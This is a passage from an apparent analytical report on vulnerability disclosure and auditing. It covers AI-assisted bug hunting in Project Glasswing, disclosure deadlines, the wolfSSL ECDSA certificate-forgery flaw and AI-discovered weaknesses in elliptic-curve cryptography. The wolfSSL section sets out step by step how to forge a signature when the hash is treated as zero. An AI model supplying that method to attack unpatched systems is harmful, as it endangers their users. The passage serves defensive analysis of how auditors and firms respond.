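1. The researcher privately sends modelload's maintainers a description of the flaw and instructions for triggering it.
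2. The maintainers reproduce the flaw on their own machines and judge how serious it is.
3. They write a patch, test it and release it in a new version.
4. They publish an advisory, often with a CVE, that names the affected versions. Only now can an ordinary scanner match the flaw.
5. The contract firm installs the new version.

Another delay can occur between the last two steps if the firm gets modelload as part of a larger product, because the makers of that product have to adopt the patch before the firm can install it. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap".

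Researchers usually set a deadline after which they will publish a flaw even without a patch, because maintainers might otherwise take as long as they like. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic normally allows 90 days from the report, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for 2027. Project Zero is also shortening its deadlines, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

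| | Earlier terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days; full details about 45 days after a patch | For reports from January 1, 2027: 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others; full details 30 days after a patch |
| Project Zero | 90 days; details 30 days after a patch that met the deadline | 90 days, patched or not; 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |

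Both give the same main reason, that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw while it is still secret. They disagree about severity, which Project Zero ignores when setting dates because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic also allows an extra 14 days if a maintainer is close to a fix, and aims for seven days in total when attackers are already using the flaw.

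Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours through a single EU platform. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists September 11, 2026 as the start of these reporting duties. They don't cover a flaw that researchers have found but nobody has exploited, so a typical Glasswing finding would not trigger a report.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

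Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects in addition to its partners' software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all at six outside security firms, then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. If the 62.4% share held for all 6,202, the search would already have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

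The totals have grown a lot since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

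Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers about it. The public still doesn't know the details of most of these flaws.

Even the maintainers don't know about some of the flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. The difference of more than 4,100 includes duplicates and flaws that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

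The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Some may be false alarms, so neither the 90.6% from May nor the 94.2% the firms had reached by November necessarily applies to them.

### Why 12% is an undercount

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then learns of the patch only if it finds the change itself. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a patch counts only if it came after the report, so the 629 patches exclude flaws that maintainers had already fixed on their own. The 5,087 reports also include false alarms and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, so the share patched could never reach 100%.

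Many reports were also recent, but that can't fully explain why so few had a known patch. Some maintainers had received theirs only days before in November, but all 1,596 reports sent by May 22 were more than five months old, well past the 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those early reports, 60% of the early reports would still have had no known patch. Some of them may have been duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals.

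A patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, but a firm may take months to install it. So although the figure undercounts patches, users aren't necessarily safer than it suggests.

The totals also don't give a flaw rate for any one system. They average about 7.5 reports for each of the 680 projects, but those range from huge projects like the Linux kernel to small libraries. The average also depends on where Anthropic looked and how fast it sent reports, since it tries to agree on a pace with a maintainer before sending a large batch. A project with no reports may be sound, or nobody may have searched it yet. A product that uses a flawed package may never run the flawed code.

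### Overloaded maintainers and a disputed ledger

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others were sending them reports too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI.

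Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That figure is probably too low, because it can only include flaws that maintainers have already patched, and they patch the easy ones first. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported.

Maintainers are getting some help. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists $2.5 million from Anthropic for the Open Source Security Foundation and Alpha-Omega, which also funded the review of 25 AI projects, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects. But the shorter deadlines add to the pressure on maintainers. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*,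 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that they will eventually "burn out and give up".

Anthropic publishes a ledger of fingerprints, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check its work later. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can compute the fingerprint of those details and compare it with the ledger entry. A match proves that Anthropic didn't change the details after publishing the fingerprint, but not that the finding was right.

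Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has criticised the ledger twice. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that it showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten findings remained unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

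The mismatch between the two counts is a fair complaint, since a public record is of little use if its totals don't agree. Patched flaws whose details were still secret may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic's definitions aren't enough to confirm this. Garrity's doubts about the share of real flaws are less convincing. They rest partly on the 245 withdrawn entries, which outnumber the fixed ones, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text, because editing changes the fingerprint. The share of real flaws also covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed.

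The deadlines are also less firm than they look. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that were already past 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. That may well be better for users than publishing unpatched flaws, but it means outsiders can't tell from the policy alone when a flaw will become public.

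### A forged certificate in wolfSSL

One Glasswing finding, CVE-2026-5194, has a complete public history. It is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that Anthropic says runs on billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which states that a certain key belongs to the bank. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and the device checks the signature with the authority's public key. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept for any website.

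Many authorities sign with ECDSA. EUCLEAK exploited the signing half of that scheme, and the wolfSSL flaw is in the checking half. The checker accepts a signature, made up of *r* and *s*, if

r = x-coordinate of (h/s)G + (r/s)Q

Here *h* is the fingerprint of the certificate's contents, *G* is a fixed public point on a curve, and *Q* is the authority's public key, another point on the curve. The divisions are modulo a public number.

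According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the library never checked that a label inside the certificate matched the type of the authority's key. It used the label, which the attacker writes, to determine how to compute *h*, and the key type to determine how to check the signature. An attacker could label the certificate as using Ed25519, a different scheme that does its own fingerprinting. The library then skipped the fingerprint and treated the resulting empty value as *h* = 0.

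With *h* = 0, the first term disappears, leaving (r/s)*Q*. The attacker picks any number *t*, computes *tQ*, uses its x-coordinate as *r*, and sets *s* = *r*/*t*. Then *r*/*s* equals *t*, and the check succeeds. The attacker doesn't need the authority's private key, and the signature works for any certificate because the certificate's contents no longer affect the check. To use the forgery, the attacker still has to steer the victim's connection to a fake server.

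Anthropic reported the flaw on March 26, 2026, and wolfSSL acknowledged it the same day. The patched version, 5.9.1, came out 13 days later, on April 8, and the CVE followed on April 9. Anthropic published the details on June 2. It has not yet released the document behind the ledger's fingerprint, because other findings mentioned in it are still secret.

The CVE was published nearly eight weeks before the full explanation and describes the flaw in much milder terms. Its text, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), mentions "reduced security" if the attacker also knows the authority's public key. Such keys are public by design, so this condition offers little protection. An auditor who read only that description in April could easily have underrated the flaw, although the severity score of 9.3 out of 10 was a clear warning.

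The flaw affected versions 3.12.0 to 5.9.1, in builds that supported ECDSA together with either of two other families of signature schemes. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 available now* gives an idea of the products involved. It lists platforms that have passed government testing or are waiting for it, including office printers from HP and Ricoh, hospital infusion pumps, and the Lenovo XClarity Controller, which manages servers. The list doesn't show which of these products had the affected settings.

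### Inside or outside the validated part

US federal agencies may buy cryptographic products only if the cryptography has a certificate under the FIPS 140-3 standard. A laboratory tests a defined part of the software, called the module, and the US standards agency NIST issues the certificate. wolfSSL's module is wolfCrypt.

Most of the flaw lay outside the module. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025) lists the 20 source files in one version of the module. The list does not include `asn.c`, the file whose code failed to compare the label with the key. According to the policy, the testing also did not cover the protocols for secure connections, apart from the approved algorithms they use. This is a scope gap for a buyer who assumed the certificate covered secure connections.

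But `ecc.c`, the file that accepted an empty fingerprint, is on the list. NIST's digital signature standard sets a minimum length for fingerprints, and the code did not enforce it. The laboratory seems to have missed this flaw because it tested signature checking with standard hash functions, which never produce an empty fingerprint. wolfSSL could reply that the policy makes the calling program responsible for using the functions in the correct order.

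The company deliberately drew the module's boundary narrowly, because most flaws occur in the code around the cryptography, and customers can update that code without touching the validated part. This worked well for secure connections, where version 5.9.1 fixes the flaw. But some customers' own programs call the module's signature check directly. wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* tells them to search their code for such calls and add a check on the fingerprint's length before each one. That check doesn't affect the certification, because it is in the customer's program.

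A customer may therefore have a valid certificate and the newest version of wolfSSL but still run a program that accepts forged signatures. NIST's *Certificate #4718* (2024), one of wolfCrypt's two current certificates, remains active until July 2029, and its latest update came two months before Anthropic reported the flaw.

Certificates can also hide the fact that two products share code. A company that uses wolfCrypt may have NIST issue a certificate in the company's name. The makers of a radio device and a desktop terminal have each done this, and their certificates have different numbers. An auditor who compared the two products by name and number might mistake the same code for two independent pieces of code.

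### What an auditor can sign while a flaw is secret

Suppose the appointment assistant connects to hospitals' servers with an affected version of wolfSSL, and the firm's auditor signs a clean report on April 1, 2026. By then, Anthropic and wolfSSL have known for six days that anyone could impersonate those servers. Neither has told the auditor, and under coordinated disclosure neither should. If the auditor only checked software versions against published flaws, the report stopped being accurate when this flaw was later published.

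**A dated conclusion.** The auditor could write that, as of April 1, the public databases listed no serious flaw in the components the firm had declared. This statement is accurate and takes little work, and a reader can see exactly what it leaves out. But a hospital that opens the report in May wants to know whether the components have serious known flaws in May, and the date shows only that the conclusion may be out of date.

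The contract between the firm and the auditor could require the auditor to revisit the conclusion when an advisory affects a component on the audited list. On April 9, the auditor would first check whether the assistant used an affected version of wolfSSL with the affected settings, and when the firm updated it. If the assistant was exposed, the auditor would then search the logs for connections to unexpected servers. The auditor would also check whether any audit evidence had arrived over a connection that wolfSSL protected, since an attacker could have replaced that evidence. The auditor would then confirm, amend or withdraw the report, and tell everyone who had received it.

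ITPro cites a VulnCheck count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. No auditor can reopen a report for every vulnerability in a client's components, so the contract needs a threshold for doing so, such as a critical rating or evidence of attacks. Severity ratings are an unreliable basis for that threshold, as the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' shows, so the contract should specify whose rating counts.

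**Early notice to auditors.** If Anthropic had told auditors about the flaw in March, the report of April 1 could have been right. But each extra person told might leak it. If 200 auditors receive a notice and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 87%. An auditor who knew about the flaw also couldn't explain it to the client or honestly sign a clean report, and delaying the signature would hint that something was wrong.

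One possible compromise is to publish a notice of a flaw without its details. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published the vendor, product and deadline within a week of each report, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). In early November 2026, for example, its *Reporting Transparency* (2025) listed flaws in Apple's image software with a deadline of January 28, 2027. An auditor can look up such a notice and mention it in a report. Auditors can't do this with Anthropic's ledger, because it hides the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

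Such a notice is riskier for a small product than for a large one. An attacker learns very little from hearing that Apple's image software has a flaw, because the software is large and surely has others. A notice about modelload would narrow the search to a small package, which an attacker with a good AI model could examine quickly. Anthropic's secrecy therefore seems safer for small open-source libraries.

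An auditor could also measure how fast the firm removes flaws instead of trying to show that the product has none. Suppose researchers report 12 serious flaws a year in the product's components, and each takes 60 days from private report to installed patch. On an average day, the product has about two reported but unpatched flaws (12 × 60/365). If the reports arrive independently, the chance of having none on the day of the audit is only 14%.

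Suppose the maintainers need 13 of those 60 days, as wolfSSL did, and the firm cuts its own share from 47 days to seven. The average falls to about 0.7 flaws, and the chance of having none rises to 52%. The auditor can check the seven-day figure against a year of the firm's update records, without knowing any secrets. Speed is therefore the most useful of the four measures for a product with many dependencies, though it still leaves the firm exposed about half the time.

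Installing patches quickly doesn't shorten the wait for maintainers to release them, and it doesn't help with a flaw in a cryptographic scheme itself, which may have no patch. It also conflicts with waiting before installing new releases, a delay that would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, so the auditor should time security fixes separately from ordinary updates.

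## Weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software patch can repair them, and an auditor learns little about them by measuring how fast a firm installs patches.

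### How a weak scheme differs from a bug

Many signatures and encrypted connections rely on elliptic curves. The owner of a key picks a secret number *d* and publishes the point

Q = dG

where *G* is a fixed public point on a curve. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second. Working backwards from *Q* to *d*, the discrete logarithm problem, would give an attacker the owner's key. On P-256, one of the most common curves, the best general method for an ordinary computer has long needed about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. A machine that does a billion billion operations a second would take about ten trillion years. With a shortcut that needs only 2<sup>80</sup>, the same machine would finish in two weeks.

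Every correct library computes the same *Q* from the same *d*, since products with different libraries could not otherwise check each other's signatures. A shortcut therefore works against all of them. The forged-certificate flaw in wolfSSL affected one library, and a new version fixed it, but neither changing libraries nor better programming fixes a weak scheme. Firefox runs two newer schemes with code that developers have mathematically proved correct, which Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes as protection against implementation bugs. If one of those schemes were weak, its code would be unsafe even though the proof still held.

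Replacing a scheme is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new one, and old certificates have to expire. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that certificates signed with the weak hash function MD5 took five years to disappear, and those signed with its successor, SHA-1, took three. Users were at risk for years after researchers showed attacks on these functions were feasible.

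A new scheme also can't protect data that someone has already recorded. An attacker who stored encrypted traffic in 2024 can read it once the scheme that protected it is broken. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* points out that an attacker who wants to impersonate a bank has to forge the signature at the time of the attack, not ten years later. Signed logs can be forged later, because an auditor may check a log from 2025 in 2027, and a forger who has the signing key by then can write any date in it.

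A mathematical advance doesn't always make an attack practical, as Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a good example, a preprint that researchers in Bochum posted in late October. Their algorithm finds *d* on a curve of *b* bits in about 2<sup>E</sup> steps, where

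E = c × b / (log b)<sup>1/4</sup>

and *c* is a constant they don't specify. For large enough curves this beats the old method. For P-256, *E* is about 152 if *c* is 1, which is slower than the old method, and about 76 if *c* is ½, which would be a disaster. The preprint gives no cost for P-256.

### Where AI systems depend on it

When a lawyer opens the contract tool in a browser, the browser and the tool's server agree on a secret key to encrypt the session, and the browser checks the signature on the tool's certificate. The tool then makes the same kind of connection to the company that runs its language model. The news site BleepingComputer found P-256 keys in the certificate chains of OpenAI, ChatGPT, xAI and Anthropic's programming interface, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). A certificate chain links a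 site's certificate to an authority that the browser trusts. Someone who recovered an authority's key could make certificates for other sites too, even sites whose own keys use a stronger scheme.

Signatures also protect the packages and model files that the tool installs. The attacker in October had to steal several tokens to publish a validly signed malicious version of LiteLLM. If the signature scheme were weak, an attacker could forge the signature using only the public key, but would still have to deliver the file. Remote attestation also depends on signatures. TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, but an attacker who could compute a chip maker's signing key could certify machines that never existed. The firm's auditor also relies on the signatures on its access logs as evidence that nobody has edited them.

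Using different suppliers gives little protection against weaknesses in the mathematics. The hospital with two booking assistants could make one firm replace the file-opening package that both assistants use, but both would probably still rely on the same few signature schemes.

### The announcements of December 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the first public warning on December 2. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports that AI developers had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography people now rely on. The NSA called this a significant threat alongside quantum computing. It urged the owners of national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Those computers could in principle break both elliptic-curve cryptography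 and RSA.

On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies jointly assessed that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be right. Mozilla's cryptographers assume that a well-funded state may now be able to break at least one widely used scheme, which would immediately endanger a few valuable targets but hardly anyone else. However, nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were.

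On December 3, the US standards agency NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older schemes, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. In Britain, Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to the agency's existing timetable. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

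The joint statement of December 5, which OpenAI published on its website, linked the discoveries to the two companies and confirmed that the government's announcement had referred to them. The public record now looks like this:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind are they? | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
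| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How does an attack work, and what does it cost? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Are the public in danger? | Not immediately, according to the companies |
| Are NIST's post-quantum standards affected? | No |

The companies' own plans also suggest how serious this is. They had expected to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk as feasible. Britain's targets are 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for everything. Whitehouse considers those dates sufficient, so people who know something about the discovery disagree about the urgency.

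### Why suspicion fell on P-256

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda examined the list of algorithms that the NSA wanted operators to find and mark as unapproved. The list included 256-bit elliptic curves and EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually uses such a curve, but omitted RSA. Valsorda concluded that those curves were probably broken or considerably weaker than people had believed, and that the attack worked on ordinary computers.

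The browser makers then made the guess seem more likely to be right. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys and show a full-page warning on sites that depend on them. Mozilla is also looking for ways to move away from P-256 but has set no date. About 27.5% of the 629 million certificates issued in November came from authorities with such keys, Infobae reports. A little more than half contained a P-256 key for the site itself, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

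None of this amounts to confirmation. Google did not cite a discovery as its reason. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and nobody has confirmed an attack in the eleven years since, so the curve's place on the list could reflect old policy. Xataka notes that this explanation doesn't account for EdDSA. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that the guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But when asked which systems were at risk, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said people should reckon with everything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Root.cz, *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*). P-256 is the most likely candidate, but an auditor would be wrong to rule out everything else.

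### The lattice papers and HAWK

Many people confused the unnamed weaknesses with four papers that Anthropic had published on November 30. Those papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The main result is an attack that would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the cryptographers who reviewed the work, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the attack would require far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. IBM helped develop both standards, but the NCSC also concluded that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography.

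The result still made Anthropic less confident in structured lattices over the long term, while the other three papers made it more confident in less structured ones. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the December 5 weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers. This distinction matters for advice: a firm that postponed its move to ML-KEM because of those papers would stay longer on the older schemes, which now have an undisclosed problem.

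HAWK was a signature scheme, also built on lattices, that NIST was considering as a future standard. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* listed it among nine candidates in the third round. Its small signatures made it attractive, at 555 bytes against 2,420 for ML-DSA. Experts had reviewed it for two years when, on July 28, Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found with one researcher in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the key strength. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength would then take 2<sup>64</sup> operations, or 18 seconds on the imaginary machine that needed ten trillion years for 2<sup>128</sup>.

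HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, though ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* attributes the removal to NIST. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so there were no products to repair or audit reports to reopen, and Anthropic could publish the attack for anyone to check. Elliptic curves are in billions of devices, so publishing an attack on them would do much more harm. Two years of expert review had not uncovered the attack on HAWK, which suggests that such review offers only limited reassurance.

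### What an auditor can sign this month

Suppose the contract firm's auditor has to sign a report on December 20, 2026. The easiest course is to leave out the announcements and repeat the statement from previous years that the firm encrypts its data and signs its logs. That statement may be entirely correct under the criteria, because no CVE names the affected algorithm and NIST's published plan does not make P-256 obsolete until after 2030.

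But this auditor knows that some widely used algorithm is weak, while the auditor in the wolfSSL example, who signed on April 1, had no way of knowing about the flaw. Saying nothing is hard to defend here, because most customers will take "encrypted" to mean that outsiders can't read their contracts, and the auditor now has a reason to doubt that.

The auditor could state the doubt in a qualified conclusion. It would say that the firm's website and logs rely on P-256 and its model files on 3,072-bit RSA, that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported weaknesses in algorithms they have not named, and that the audit did not assess whether either algorithm the firm uses is affected. But nearly every firm would get the same paragraph, so customers could not use it to compare suppliers and would soon stop reading it. Naming the algorithms and where the firm uses them makes the paragraph more useful,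 because customers can look them up in the report once OpenAI and Anthropic say which algorithms are affected.

The auditor should also say which findings depended on signatures. If a year of access logs counted as evidence only because their P-256 signatures were valid, the auditor could compare a sample with copies that the cloud provider kept. How much of this is worth doing depends on who might want to forge the evidence. If Mozilla's assumption is right, the attack is within reach of states, but few states care about one law firm's access logs. More would probably care about an audit of whether a frontier developer has kept its model weights safe.

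The third possible conclusion is about readiness, meaning how long the firm would need to replace each algorithm. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys*, an opinion piece about infrastructure, argues that buyers should demand a tested and costed ability to change cryptography instead of a supplier's promise of compatibility. An auditor can watch such a test. The result is useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, and it does distinguish one firm from another.

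Readiness doesn't show whether the system is safe today, though, and it can't protect recorded traffic. If the firm finishes its migration in June 2027 and an attacker breaks the old scheme in 2035, the attacker can read every contract they recorded before June 2027. The best report this month would probably combine the specific qualification with a tested readiness conclusion, and both start from a list of the firm's cryptography.

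### Listing the cryptography and practising a change

Because a software bill of materials leaves out algorithms, the firm has to record them in a cryptographic inventory. According to Qryptonic (2025), NIST's white paper CSWP 39, published on December 19, 2025, recommends that the inventory cover application code, libraries, hardware, firmware, communication protocols and services. Qryptonic sells such inventories, so its own alarming figures about clients deserve some caution. It also reports NIST's point that replacing one standard cipher, Triple DES, with its successor, AES, took 23 years. The present change is larger because it replaces all the public-key algorithms.

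For the contract tool, the inventory and the results of a trial might look like this:

| Use | Scheme | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on keys with browsers | X25519, a 256-bit curve | The firm | One day |
| The website's certificate | P-256 | The firm and a certificate authority | Two days, to the larger curve P-384 |
| Updates to the program on lawyers' laptops | EdDSA | The firm and every customer | Four months |
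| Model files | 3,072-bit RSA | The firm | One week |
| Access logs | P-256 | The firm | One week, for new entries |
| The server's attestation reports | Fixed by the chip | The chip's maker | Needs new hardware |

Cryptographic agility is the ability to make these changes without disrupting the business. It requires suitable hardware as well as flexible software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA's list of actions includes providing enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. An ML-DSA signature is about 38 times as long as an EdDSA one, so a device that reserves 64 bytes for a signature can't accept it. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the NSA also singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because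 their algorithms may be hard to change during a device's life. Hardware roots of trust are the built-in keys from which a device's other checks start. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The laptops are the most urgent entry in the table. The program on each one accepts only updates signed with the old key, so the firm has to deliver the new key in one last update signed that way. An attacker who can forge the old signature can also send an update, so the firm has to finish this change before anyone can use the weakness. A four-month trial result suggests starting now. After that update, the program must refuse old signatures. If it accepts them as a fallback, as the draft patch for SGLang fell back to pickle, the attacker will use the old scheme.

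The old log entries need different treatment. The firm can compute a fingerprint of all its past logs today and give it to someone independent, such as the auditor. Anyone who later forges a 2025 entry will be unable to make the logs match that fingerprint. Mozilla understands the advance to concern a public-key scheme, whereas fingerprints come from hash functions, which are not public-key schemes.

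No certificate authority that browsers trust offers post-quantum certificates yet, so the best the firm can do for its website is to use a stronger conventional certificate. Google expects post-quantum certificates to become available early in 2027. Of 40 well-known sites in a test that Xataka cites, 37 already used post-quantum encryption, but none used post-quantum signatures.

### Running an old and a new scheme together

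Most of those 37 sites probably use a hybrid, which combines an old scheme and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The usual hybrid for connections, X25519MLKEM768, derives the session key from both an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein defends hybrids, arguing that the new schemes are still maturing (Bitcoinist's *The NSA Is Trying To Backdoor Bitcoin, Warns Peter Todd* summarises the dispute).

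Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 10% chance of a practical attack on the old scheme and a 5% chance of one on the new. If the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.5%. They may not be independent, since people are using the same AI models to search for weaknesses in both. If two percentage points of each risk come from a single advance that would break both schemes, the chance that both are broken is 2.2%. That is more than four times as high, but still less than half the 5% risk of using the new scheme alone.

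A hybrid has to require both parts. If a program accepts either an old or a new signature, an attacker needs to break only one scheme, and the chance that at least one is broken is 14.5% in the independent case. A hybrid also doesn't help if both halves come from one library with a flawed random number generator. And if the December weaknesses do affect X25519, today's hybrids are already relying on ML-KEM alone, and a better lattice attack could break them. This is a good reason for NIST to standardise more schemes with different mathematical foundations, even less efficient ones. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers recommend this in advice reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

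The case is less clear for signatures. Valsorda had earlier recommended replacing hybrid authentication with ML-DSA alone, according to daily.dev's *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*.

### Whether to name the algorithm

The argument for keeping the algorithm's name secret is that defenders need time and the name could help attackers. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group could too, and the companies point out that there are also labs outside the United States. If finding an attack costs anything like the $100,000 it took to find the one on HAWK, knowing the name would save a hostile state most of the search. Firms would take much longer to respond, since even a well-prepared one may need months.

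But without the name, neither a firm nor its auditor can check whether the firm is exposed or decide which system to fix first. The secrecy is also uneven. Cloudflare's Prince confirmed in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* that he had been briefed, while the makers of Firefox had to plan from public hints. Attackers can read those hints too. A state's cryptographers can follow Valsorda's reasoning at least as well as a small software firm can, so each new hint makes withholding the name less useful.

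Keeping the method secret is easier to justify than keeping the name secret. Short of full disclosure, the companies could publish which older schemes withstood their attacks and how hard they tried to break them, as the same group of cryptographers has asked AI labs to do. They have already given this reassurance about NIST's post-quantum standards, but have not said how hard they tried to break them. If they published both the results and the effort for P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, firms would know whether their stopgaps are sound, but attackers would have fewer schemes to consider.

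The companies could also publish a fingerprint of their findings now, as Anthropic does in its ledger of software bugs. They would have to add random text to the findings before computing it, so that nobody could identify them by guessing. In late November, the cryptocurrency developer Charles Hoskinson posted a fingerprint of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper without adding random text, and somebody worked out the title within a day or so. The name of an algorithm would be much easier to guess.

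Anthropic's rules for software bugs set a deadline for publication, normally 90 days after a bug is reported, but the joint statement sets none for these weaknesses. An auditor who signs a qualified report in December can agree with the client to reopen it when the name comes out but, without a deadline, can't tell customers how long that will take.
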